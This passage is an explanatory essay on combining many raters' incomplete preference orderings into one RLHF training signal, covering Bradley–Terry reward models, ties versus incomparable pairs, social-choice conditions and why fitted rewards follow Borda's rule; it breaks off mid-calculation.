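# Combining many raters' incomplete value orderings into one training signal

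## What does it mean to combine incomplete orderings into one training signal?

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgments. They show a person two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the system so that it gives more answers of the better kind. The people who make these judgments, called raters, disagree with one another. A rater may also find neither of two answers better without thinking them equally good, in which case the rater's ordering of the answers is incomplete. Training works towards a single target, so the raters' orderings, including any incomplete ones, have to be combined into one signal.

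Social choice theory, the mathematical study of turning a group's individual rankings into a collective ranking or decision, has dealt with problems like this since the 1950s. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should draw on it, partly because developers who train on judgments from diverse people are already combining those judgments, usually by a rule that nobody chose on purpose.

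### One comparison, from rater to trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer starts with a pretrained language model, a network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and fine-tunes it on sample questions with good answers so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Next, the developer collects comparisons from raters and uses them to train another network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams rarely go through this sequence just once, and they keep revising the comparisons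 and the reward model as they go.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible answer bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another warmly suggests one quick run-through and says it is fine to rest afterwards. A rater reads both and marks a preference, perhaps on a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle or an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. Suppose the rater slightly prefers the warm answer. Developers have often reduced such ratings to a binary signal before training, so that a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. The resulting dataset entry contains the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

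The reward model learns from that entry through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to the chance of winning a comparison. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to question $x$. The probability that a rater chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared these scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings likewise predicts who will win.

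Training lowers $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the dataset. For the warm-over-blunt entry, this loss is about 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the warm answer is one point ahead, and 1.31 if it is one point behind. Training therefore raises the warm answer's score relative to the blunt one's. Because the reward model is a network that generalises, this also raises the scores of other answers with a similar tone, including answers that no rater will ever read. In the final stage, the language model shifts towards those answers, so one person's slight preference affects how it behaves.

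The formula has no term for who made a comparison. The developer pools all raters' comparisons in one dataset and fits one function $r$ to it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises this as a strong assumption, since raters vary and a single reward cannot always summarise their preferences faithfully.

A written constitution can replace many of these comparisons. People write a list of principles, and a language model reads a pair of answers along with some of the principles and picks the answer that fits them better. These labels then train a reward model just as raters' labels do. Someone still has to decide whose principles to include and how to merge competing drafts, which means combining people's judgments about principles instead of their judgments about answers.

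### Ranked, tied, unranked, unobserved

The notation $x \succeq y$ means that a rater judges $x$ at least as good as $y$. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) treats such judgments as arrows between options and lists the properties that a set of arrows can have. The set is reflexive if every option is at least as good as itself. It is transitive if $x \succeq z$ whenever $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$. It is complete if every two different options have an arrow between them in at least one direction.

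An incomplete ordering is reflexive and transitive and need not be complete. (It may be complete: an ordinary ranking counts as an incomplete ordering that happens to have no gaps.) For any two options, a rater's ordering then leaves these possibilities:

- $x$ is above $y$ when $x \succeq y$ holds and $y \succeq x$ does not, and $y$ is above $x$ in the opposite case.
- $x$ and $y$ are tied when both hold. The rater judges them exactly as good as each other.
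- $x$ and $y$ are unranked, or incomparable, when neither holds.

Calling two answers tied is a definite judgment, since anything ranked above one must also be ranked above the other. A rater who leaves them unranked makes no such commitment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls these unranked cases preferential gaps. Its example is a person choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

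An unobserved pair is one that the developer never asked the rater to compare. The rater may have a firm view of it, consider it a tie, or be unable to rank it, so we can't infer their view from the missing comparison.

These distinctions are easy to lose. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. They could pick a clip, mark the two as equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded a tie by giving each clip half the weight, and they left out of the database any pair the rater couldn't compare. The database therefore didn't distinguish pairs that a rater had considered and left unranked from pairs that the rater had never seen.

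That design at least let raters report the gap. In its summary of the standard setup, *RENEW* (2026) lists three label values, 0 and 1 for a preference either way and 0.5 for "equally preferred", with no label for an unranked pair. Many interfaces for language models are stricter still. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) objects that raters typically have to choose one of the two answers and cannot reply that they find them incomparable. A rater who cannot compare the answers may choose more or less at random, and choose differently when shown the same pair again. The paper proves that such a rater will look irrational to a system that learns from the choices, even though the rater's judgments contain no mistake. So a pair that a rater cannot rank can appear in the dataset as a missing entry,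 a tie, or a preference that changes from one day to the next.

### Telling a gap from a tie

When a rater prefers neither of two answers, the rater may consider them equally good or may have no ranking between them. Philosophers distinguish these cases with a test that Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument. The best-known example is Joseph Raz's, from 1986. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. Suppose the legal career now came with a slightly higher salary. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. Many people still cannot put either first, so it follows that the original careers were not equal.

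The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general form. Suppose that

1. $A$ is neither better nor worse than $B$,
2. $A^+$, a slightly improved $A$, is better than $A$, and
3. $A^+$ is not better than $B$.

Then $A$ and $B$ are not equally good either. If they were, $A^+$ would be above $B$ by transitivity, because $A^+$ is above $A$. That contradicts the third premise.

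The same procedure works on chatbot answers. Suppose a rater picks neither the blunt nor the warm reply to the panicking presenter. We correct a spelling mistake in the blunt reply, check that the rater prefers the corrected version to the original, and then ask the rater to compare it with the warm reply. If the rater still puts neither first, the original pair was unranked. If the corrected reply now wins, the original pair may have been tied, or the gap may have been narrow enough for the correction to close, so the test can rule out a tie but cannot confirm one. There is also a dispute over whether the gaps it finds are real or come from vague words and missing knowledge. That dispute bears on why people leave pairs unranked and does not affect the test's use in distinguishing unranked pairs from ties.

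### Why a score has no gaps

A reward model gives each answer one number, and any two numbers can be compared, so the resulting ordering is always complete. Even if every rater left a pair unranked, or no rater ever saw it, the model still scores one answer higher than the other or, very rarely, scores them the same.

Equal scores, and the 50% probability that goes with them, represent a tie, so they cannot record a gap in a rater's ordering. The small-improvement test shows why. If $r(A) = r(B)$ and $r(A^+)$ is greater than $r(A)$ by any amount, then $r(A^+)$ is also greater than $r(B)$, whereas a gap can remain after a small improvement to $A$.

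Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this among the main limits of reward functions, but they also give the case for using them. A list of comparisons, gaps included, would take up enormous space and give little or no guidance about an answer that nobody had compared. A score is compact and covers new cases. A reward model is useful mostly because it ranks pairs that no rater has ranked, so we can't simply call every such ranking an error. We need an argument for which of these rankings the raters' judgments support.

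### What a fair rule might have to satisfy

Social choice theorists call the collection of raters' orderings, one for each rater, a profile. A rule for combining them takes a profile and returns an ordering for the group. In the classical problem, both the raters' rankings and the group's ranking must be complete. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter from a textbook on learning from human preferences, defines its "social welfare function" this way.

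The choice of rule can change the result even when every rater ranks every option. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 raters and three options, which three accepted rules order differently. Scoring the options by their position in each ranking gives C, B, A. Eliminating the option with the fewest first places and then recounting gives A, B, C. Comparing the options in pairs, and dropping the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, gives B, C, A.

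Theorists therefore ask what conditions any acceptable rule should satisfy. Two conditions recur, and Kenneth Arrow used both in the 1951 theorem that founded the modern field.

**Unanimity** requires the group to rank $x$ above $y$ if every rater does. This condition is hard to object to, but it is weak, because it doesn't apply to a pair if even one rater leaves it unranked.

**Independence** requires the group's ranking of $x$ and $y$ to depend only on how the raters rank $x$ and $y$. If several raters change their minds about a third answer, but no rater's view of the blunt reply against the warm one changes, the group's ranking of those two must not change either. When orderings can be incomplete, "how the raters rank $x$ and $y$" includes whether each rater ranks the pair at all.

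### Three raters who do not contradict one another

Disagreement and incompleteness usually occur together, which makes it hard to see the effect of each. The following example has incompleteness without disagreement. Three raters judge answers $a$, $b$ and $c$. Rater 1 ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$. Rater 2 says only that $a$ is above $b$. Rater 3 says only that $b$ is above $c$.

| | $a$ and $b$ | $b$ and $c$ | $a$ and $c$ |
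|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | $a$ above | $b$ above | $a$ above |
| Rater 2 | $a$ above | unranked | unranked |
| Rater 3 | unranked | $b$ above | unranked |

Each rater's ordering is transitive, and no two raters contradict each other, since no column contains both an answer and its reverse. The gaps are also real gaps rather than ties. If rater 2 thought $c$ tied with both $a$ and $b$, then $a$ and $b$ would also be tied, but rater 2 puts $a$ above $b$. This is the small-improvement pattern again, with $a$ as the improved version of $b$. Rater 3's judgments have the same structure, with $b$ as the improved version of $c$. No set of scores fits rater 2 exactly. If $a$ gets two points and $b$ gets one, any score for $c$ will rank it above or below at least one of them.

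An obvious candidate for the group's preference is $a$ above $b$ above $c$, because it is the only complete ranking that agrees with every comparison the raters have made.

Only rater 1 ranks $a$ against $c$; the other two considered the pair and declined to rank it. Unanimity doesn't help, because there is no pair that all three rank. Independence rules out inferring $a$ over $c$ from the chain through $b$, even though two raters support each link, because the inference uses comparisons with $b$ to settle a question about $a$ and $c$. The chain would also look odd without rater 1, since one remaining rater would supply only the first link and the other only the second. Endriss and Grandi discuss this case, where pooling the two raters' judgments leaves out the comparison between $a$ and $c$, and restoring transitivity would add a judgment that neither holds.

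How to treat the gaps also depends on where they came from. If raters 2 and 3 had never seen the missing pairs, filling the gaps from rater 1's ranking would be a guess about their answers, which more questions could check. In the example they saw the pairs and left them unranked, so a group ranking that fills the gaps goes beyond what two of the three raters were prepared to say, while one that keeps the gaps may discard information that nobody disputes. Common methods of combining judgments give different results on these nine cells, and it is not obvious which result, if any, the three raters should recognise as theirs.

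## What can it mean when a rater ranks neither answer higher?

Raters 2 and 3 in the example above each looked at two pairs and ranked neither answer higher. They could have done this for several reasons, and how a developer may use the label depends on the reason.

In the example of the panicking presenter, the rater may not know whether the presentation is a class exercise or a job interview, and the better reply may depend on it. The developer can then supply the missing fact or pass the pair to someone who knows it, and should treat the pair as unobserved until then. The user's message may also have two readings, one asking for a plan and one asking for reassurance, and the rater might rank the blunt reply higher on one reading and the warm reply higher on the other. Adding raters won't resolve that ambiguity, but the developer can split the entry into two questions or train the system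 to ask what the user meant.

Sometimes the replies are equally good, and a tie label is correct. In other cases, the rater may judge each reply acceptable on its own. That rater may still prefer one of them, so the developer should record two acceptances and ask for a ranking as a separate question.

The rater may also know all the facts, understand the message, and care about both candour and kindness, but have no settled way of weighing one against the other. In that case, the accurate record is an unranked pair. Or the rater may have no view and click something just to finish the task. That label carries no information about anyone's values, so the developer should leave it out.

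A dataset with one label per comparison mixes these cases together. The best data on how often they occur measure disagreement between raters, which is related to but distinct from gaps in one rater's ordering.

### Ambiguous prompts and differing tastes

For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two public datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could mark a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Leaving aside pairs on which raters reported only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. HelpSteer2's creators had dropped the pairs with high disagreement from their main release.

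The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and classified their causes, allowing more than one per case. Length was the most common, at 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts accounted for 20% and 22%. For example, when a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other displayed a command line. Errors in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, accounted for 14% and 24%. Classifying the causes took judgment, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately well, but most of the disagreements clearly weren't careless mistakes.

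When a prompt is ambiguous, a rater who notices both readings may have no overall ranking of the answers. Two raters who each notice a different reading can disagree about which answer is better.

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on these data, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A model trained on the majority label for each MultiPref pair gave its favoured answer an average 79% chance of winning where no rater opposed the majority, 80% where raters diverged, and still 66% where most raters had called the answers tied. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67%, 66% and 58%, which made the model less confident overall but no better at separating agreement from disagreement. A model that predicted a spread of rewards for each answer was better at identifying the divided pairs, scoring 0.16 higher on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing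 and 1 is perfect.

### When several answers will do

When raters must choose the better of two answers, their choice cannot show that they would have been content with both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three chatbot answers to a question was acceptable. Three participants judged each of 107 questions, many of them about religion, language or ethnicity in Malaysia. The researchers illustrate how different answers can both be acceptable with the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if one means the larger country formed that year.

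Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgments. On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. A method that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others.

Participants marked about 65% of all answers acceptable. If each of those verdicts had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of "acceptable", about 80% of questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore reflects participants' acceptance of most of what they saw, and is weak evidence that distinct local perspectives backed particular answers. Participants' written reasons are better evidence for that, but Chua and colleagues present them as illustrations. Accepting two answers also doesn't reveal whether a participant considered them tied, left them unranked,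 or preferred one. But a forced choice would have hidden even the fact that participants accepted more than one answer, because with one click per question every participant would have appeared to have a single favourite.

### Evidence that people have gaps

Economists have looked for incomplete orderings in choices between gambles, where they can pay people for answering carefully. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave participants 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Participants won €15 if the ball drawn was the colour they had chosen. The mix in urn A was known and changed by five balls from one choice to the next, while the mix in urn B was unknown and stayed the same. Participants could choose either urn or a middle option, "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair chance device selected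 the urn.

Someone with a complete ordering should take the middle option at most once. Five more winning balls make urn A better, so urn B cannot be exactly as good as urn A both before and after the change. This is the small-improvement argument with money at stake. The researchers excluded participants who had made plainly bad choices. Of the remaining 35, 48% took the middle option at least twice. When the researchers replaced urn B with a guaranteed €7.50, only about 10% of a new group took the middle option that often. Carelessness, or trouble telling close options apart, should have produced the same pattern in both versions.

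People might also choose the chance device because they like randomising, since a coin flip between the urns hedges against picking the wrong one. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate the two explanations. Again, about half of the participants showed the puzzling pattern. About half of those made choices that fitted only incomplete preferences, about a third made choices that fitted only a liking for randomisation, and the rest fitted both. So the choices of about a quarter of all participants point specifically to incomplete preferences.

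In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let participants report gaps in their preferences directly. In the main experiment, 639 people recruited online compared gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's tastes, then based payment on what the estimate predicted that person would choose in a new question. "Don't know" answers were left out of the estimate, so participants had a reason to give that answer when a choice would misrepresent them.

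About 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants seemed to distinguish not knowing from a tie. When the experiment paired a gamble with itself, 93% called the two the same and under 1% said they didn't know. Participants also answered "don't know" for gambles that differed a lot and reported ties for gambles that were closer together, so most "don't know" answers don't seem to come from options being too similar to tell apart. When the researchers hid some of the amounts or replaced them with tangled arithmetic, 76% of a new group answered "don't know" at least once. Two chatbot answers usually differ in more ways than two simple gambles, so 3% is probably too low an estimate for chatbot comparisons, though that is an extrapolation.

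A rival view is that all such gaps are just uncertainty. On this view, people have a complete ranking, but they lack some fact or haven't worked out what they think. It can also explain why small improvements fail to settle a choice. If I think there is a 50% chance that the legal career is the better one, a slightly higher salary might raise that to 51%, and I would still decline to say which is better.

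Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether people report gaps in their rankings because they lack facts. Among participants unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, but so did 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers stated the probabilities, the share was 37%, almost the same as in the main experiment. Uncertainty about the facts therefore explains little of what they found. Uncertainty about one's own tastes is harder to rule out. A person who says "I don't know how I rank" two gambles may have no settled attitude to risk, or may have one and be unable to identify it, and the experiment cannot show which.

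Researchers can also define preference so that no gaps remain, by counting only what a person chooses under one fixed procedure. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes this approach and reviews experiments in which people's preferences reversed when researchers described the same options differently. An ordering defined this way is therefore complete only for one way of asking.

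The dispute matters for training. If the rater is only uncertain, a predicted probability near 50% describes the rater reasonably well, and time or information should move it. If the rater has a real gap, time and information won't help. The experiments show that many people report gaps and don't use the word to mean ties, but they don't rule out a hidden ranking.

### What a forced choice records

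Benavoli and colleagues, who object to interfaces that force a choice, also model how a rater makes one. Suppose a rater judges replies by candour and by kindness. Let $\Delta_1$ be the blunt reply's lead in candour and $\Delta_2$ its lead in kindness, which is negative if the warm reply is kinder. If the two leads have opposite signs, the rater has no ranking. A rater who must choose anyway puts some weight $w$ on candour and $1-w$ on kindness, and picks the reply with the higher total. The weight isn't fixed. It varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value $t$, with a spread of about $\tau$. The chance of choosing the blunt reply is then approximately

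$$P(\text{blunt}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t\Delta_1+(1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

Let $t$ be 0.6 and $\tau$ be 0.1, and suppose the blunt reply leads by two points in candour and trails by two in kindness. Its weighted lead is 0.4, and the formula gives a probability of $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, that the rater picks it. The same rater picks the warm reply about one time in six. Suppose instead that the blunt reply leads by 0.4 on both values. The weighted lead is still 0.4, but no weight could reverse it, so the rater picks the blunt reply every time. A learner that assumes a single scale of value will attribute the difference to random error, when it comes from a conflict between the rater's values.

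Benavoli and colleagues study an AI assistant that can either act or defer to a person. They prove that deferring to a rational person never leaves the assistant worse off. If the person appears error-prone and the assistant is certain of the person's values, deferring is never its best option. Forced choices can therefore make it seem that the assistant should override a rational person, and letting the person report gaps in their value ordering removes the problem. The argument assumes that the weights a person gives to conflicting values vary from one choice to the next. If a rater settles every conflict the same way, say by always choosing the kinder reply, their choices will look consistent and the learner will wrongly infer a preference from a habit.

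The experiment by Nielsen and Rigotti supports the prediction. Each participant also made the same comparisons without the "same" and "don't know" options. Violations of transitivity rose from 1.7% of strict preferences to 4.0% of forced choices, and 29% of the violations involved a pair that the participant had elsewhere called tied or unranked. Participants also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated freely. These reversals were most common on the pairs that other participants left unranked, with correlations of about 0.8. If every reversal counts as a hidden gap, 98% of participants had at least one. This count is generous, because ordinary mistakes would also cluster on difficult pairs.

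Inconsistent answers may also come from people with no opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check for this before combining ratings. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. In the two datasets the paper analyzes, some people rated very similar material twice. Their two scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of such cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, and in 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

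The researchers examined 44 inconsistencies in PRISM where the prompt and answer were identical. They attributed 57% to people with no real opinion, 32% to people who formed a judgment on the spot from whatever seemed relevant, and 9% to misreadings of the task. They recommend leaving out or downweighting the first group, asking better questions for the second, and fixing the task or screening raters for the third.

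Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. A rater torn between candour and kindness would fail the same consistency test as a rater who doesn't care, and the researchers separate the two mainly by asking whether the content gives people anything to have a view about. That works for greetings, but on contested questions a filter for consistency would tend to remove raters whose values conflict and keep those who see only one side.

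### Why a tie label misdescribes a gap

Developers who want to avoid forced choices have usually discarded the difficult pairs, as Christiano and colleagues did with their video clips, or offered a tie label. A tie label keeps the pair, and statisticians have had models for it for over fifty years. Rao and Kupper proposed one in 1967, in which an answer wins only if its lead passes a threshold. Davidson's model, from 1970, adds a third outcome to Bradley–Terry. If $d$ is the difference in score between $y_1$ and $y_2$,

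$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu},\qquad P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With $\nu=0$ this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With $\nu=1$, the chance of a tie is 33% for equal scores, 31% when one answer is a point ahead and 18% when it is three points ahead. Researchers brought both models into the training of language models in 2024.

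These models are more flexible than recording a tie as half a win for each side. They allow ties between answers with unequal scores, so they can accommodate a pair that stays unranked after one small improvement to one of the answers, but not after two. Suppose a rater sees the blunt reply in its original form, with one spelling mistake corrected, and with a second correction added. The rater prefers each corrected version to the one before it, but ranks none of the three against the warm reply. The interface records the three comparisons with the warm reply as ties.

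Whatever score the model gives the warm reply, that score will differ from the score of the worst or the best blunt version by at least the smaller of the two improvements. For any difference in score, the probabilities of a tie and of a win for the higher-scored answer add up to less than 1, and ties become less likely as the difference grows. So the model must give one of the "ties" or one of the corrections a probability below 50%, whatever scores it assigns and whatever value $\nu$ takes. The rater's judgments are consistent, but the model fails because it treats "neither is higher" as a sign that two answers are close together on one scale.

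A person who thinks two things are equally good should also be happy to let chance decide, while a person who can't compare them may not be. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) uses this difference in an experiment. Participants who chose every item on a menu received one at random at no cost, while those who later switched to an item they had passed over lost some money. But willingness to let chance decide doesn't prove a tie, since many of the people who repeatedly did so in the urn experiments cannot have been indifferent each time. Recording that a rater can't compare two answers requires a separate "incomparable" label in the interface and a model that can use it.

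### How the rater's role changes the meaning of a gap

Even an accurate record of a gap in a rater's ordering doesn't establish who may fill it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles raters can play and observes that developers often mix them without saying so.

Under the first, *extension*, raters apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Developers check these raters against model answers and can overrule them freely. A gap then means that the rater cannot tell what the designers would want, which suggests that the instructions are unclear. The designers can fill the gap themselves.

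Raters may instead supply *evidence*. If the question is whether an answer is medically accurate, the developer should choose raters for their knowledge. A gap then means that this rater has nothing to contribute, and the developer should ask someone better informed. If the question is what a community finds offensive, a gap is part of the result. Suppose 40% of a representative sample think one answer worse, 35% think the other worse and 25% cannot rank them. Forcing that 25% to choose would produce a two-way split that misreports the community's opinion.

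Under the third role, *authority*, raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it will affect. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, and their standing depends on how representatively they were selected instead of on their expertise. If such raters consider a pair and decline to rank it, a developer who substitutes a reward model's guess makes a decision that belonged to the raters. But the system still has to give some answer, so the raters' authority is incomplete unless they or the developer have settled what happens when they don't rank a pair.

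Coyne recommends splitting the rater's task into separate dimensions and choosing what role raters play in each. Specialists might provide evidence about accuracy, trained staff might apply the designers' house style, and a representative panel might decide contested moral questions. This would also make missing rankings easier to interpret, since a rater who cannot say which answer is better overall may still be able to say which is more accurate.

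Coyne takes majority rule as a natural starting point for raters with authority, but it is unclear what counts as a majority when some raters leave a pair unranked. If five of twelve panel members rank the blunt reply higher, three rank the warm reply higher and four leave the pair unranked, the blunt reply has a majority of those who ranked the pair but not of the whole panel.

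## What does ordinary reward training do with gaps and disagreements?

The panel of twelve would produce different datasets under different interfaces. If the four members who left the pair unranked may skip it, the developer gets five labels for the blunt reply and three for the warm one, so the blunt reply's share is 62.5%. If they must choose and pick at random, each reply gains about two labels, and the blunt reply's share drops to about 58%. Reward training can run on either dataset. Fitting one score per answer to the pooled labels amounts to a rule for combining raters who disagree or abstain, even though nobody wrote that rule down, and we can work out what it is.

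### Why the fitted scores follow Borda's rule

Take a single question, and suppose raters compare pairs of answers that the developer draws at random from a fixed set. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of labels on $y$ and $z$ that favour $y$. The Borda score of $y$, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is its average share against an opponent $z$ drawn from the set:

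$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to labels from a mixed population ranks answers in the order of their Borda scores. In these scores, a draw that pairs an answer with itself counts as half a win. The underlying equation is much older, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof.

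Training minimises the average loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

At the best fit, nudging any one score up or down makes no difference to first order, so the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero. Each opponent $z$ contributes $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y\succ z)$ to that derivative, which is the model's predicted chance that $y$ wins minus the share of labels that $y$ actually won. Averaging over opponents and setting the result to zero gives

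$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = B(y)$$

So the fit matches each answer's predicted average win rate to its real one. The predicted rate depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and rises with it, because every answer is compared against the same set of answers with the same rewards. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

The proof assumes that the developer knows the label shares for every pair and can score each answer independently, and that a best fit exists. In practice, developers have only a handful of labels per question and use a network that ties all the scores together. A best fit may not exist either, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees one and preserves the ranking by Borda score.

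Borda's rule can fail to rank a majority's favourite first. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red above green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red above green. Red wins every comparison with green and 40% of those with blue, so its average win rate is 0.7. Blue wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, for an average of 0.6, and green averages 0.2. The reward model therefore ranks red first, although three of the five people like blue best.

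This result is defensible, since everyone ranks red first or second and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this helps explain why trained models can feel like "the safe average", even when nobody trained them to be cautious. This explanation is a prediction from the mathematics, and bland answers have other plausible causes.

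The rule also rewards strategic labelling, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three people who like blue best pretend to rank red last, red's score falls to 0.4 while blue's stays at 0.6, so blue wins.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the ranking

Ordinary reward training violates independence. In the colour example, suppose the two people who put red first move green from second place to last. All five still rank red and blue as before, so independence requires the group's ranking of those two to stay the same. But blue now beats green in every label, so its Borda score rises to 0.8 and overtakes red's 0.7.

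The developer can cause the same reversal without any rater changing their mind, by drawing green less often for comparison. With the original rankings, red leads only because it does better against green than blue does. Red finishes first only if green makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn, and below that share blue finishes first.

Unobserved pairs have a related effect. If nobody compares red with blue, red beats green every time in the remaining labels, and blue beats green 60% of the time. The fit then puts red well above blue, even though three of the five people prefer blue to red.

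Language models make this problem worse because they often write the same answer several times in slightly different words. Suppose raters' opinions of the colours stay the same, but the set now contains red, green, blue and three near-copies of blue. Green is now only a sixth of the set, so blue moves ahead of red. Adding three near-copies of red instead has the same effect, because the result depends on how often the answers are compared with green.

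*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit, even with a penalty on large scores, is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, and proposes weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. Answers in a crowded region then share their influence, while an unusual answer counts for more. The weighted fit is provably stable when near-duplicates are added, and an experiment with neural networks agreed with the theory. But this guarantee holds only relative to the measure of distance between answers that the developer chooses. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" may be close by one measure and far apart by another.

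### Fitting the three raters who never contradict one another

Unlike the raters in these examples, the three from the beginning don't disagree, so they show what the fit does with gaps alone. Rater 1 ranks $a$ above $b$ above $c$, rater 2 says only that $a$ is above $b$, and rater 3 says only that $b$ is above $c$.

Suppose first that the interface lets raters skip any pair they can't rank. The developer collects two labels for $a$ over $b$, two for $b$ over $c$, and one for $a$ over $c$. These labels don't conflict, and the fit orders the answers $a$, $b$, $c$.

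The labels don't determine how far apart the scores should be. Any scores in that order agree with every label, and doubling them all makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so no finite scores minimise it. In practice the developer stops training early or penalises large scores, and that choice determines how confident the model is. For example, suppose the developer adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared scores to the total loss on the five labels. With $\lambda = 1$, the model gives a 69% chance to $a$ over $b$, the same to $b$ over $c$, and 83% to $a$ over $c$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the same labels, these become 90%, 90% and 99%.

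The pair $a$ and $c$ gets the highest confidence either way, though only one rater ranked it. It would still get the highest confidence without rater 1, even though no remaining rater ranked $a$ against $c$. With one label for $a$ over $b$ and one for $b$ over $c$, the fit puts $a$ above $c$ by twice the margin it gives either labelled pair.

Now suppose the interface forces a choice, and raters flip a coin for pairs they haven't ranked. All three raters label all three pairs equally often. For $a$ over $b$, raters 1 and 2 always choose $a$ and rater 3 chooses it half the time, so the expected share is $(1 + 1 + \tfrac12)/3$, or 0.83. The share is also 0.83 for $b$ over $c$. For $a$ over $c$, only rater 1 always chooses $a$, so the share is $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12)/3$, or 0.67.

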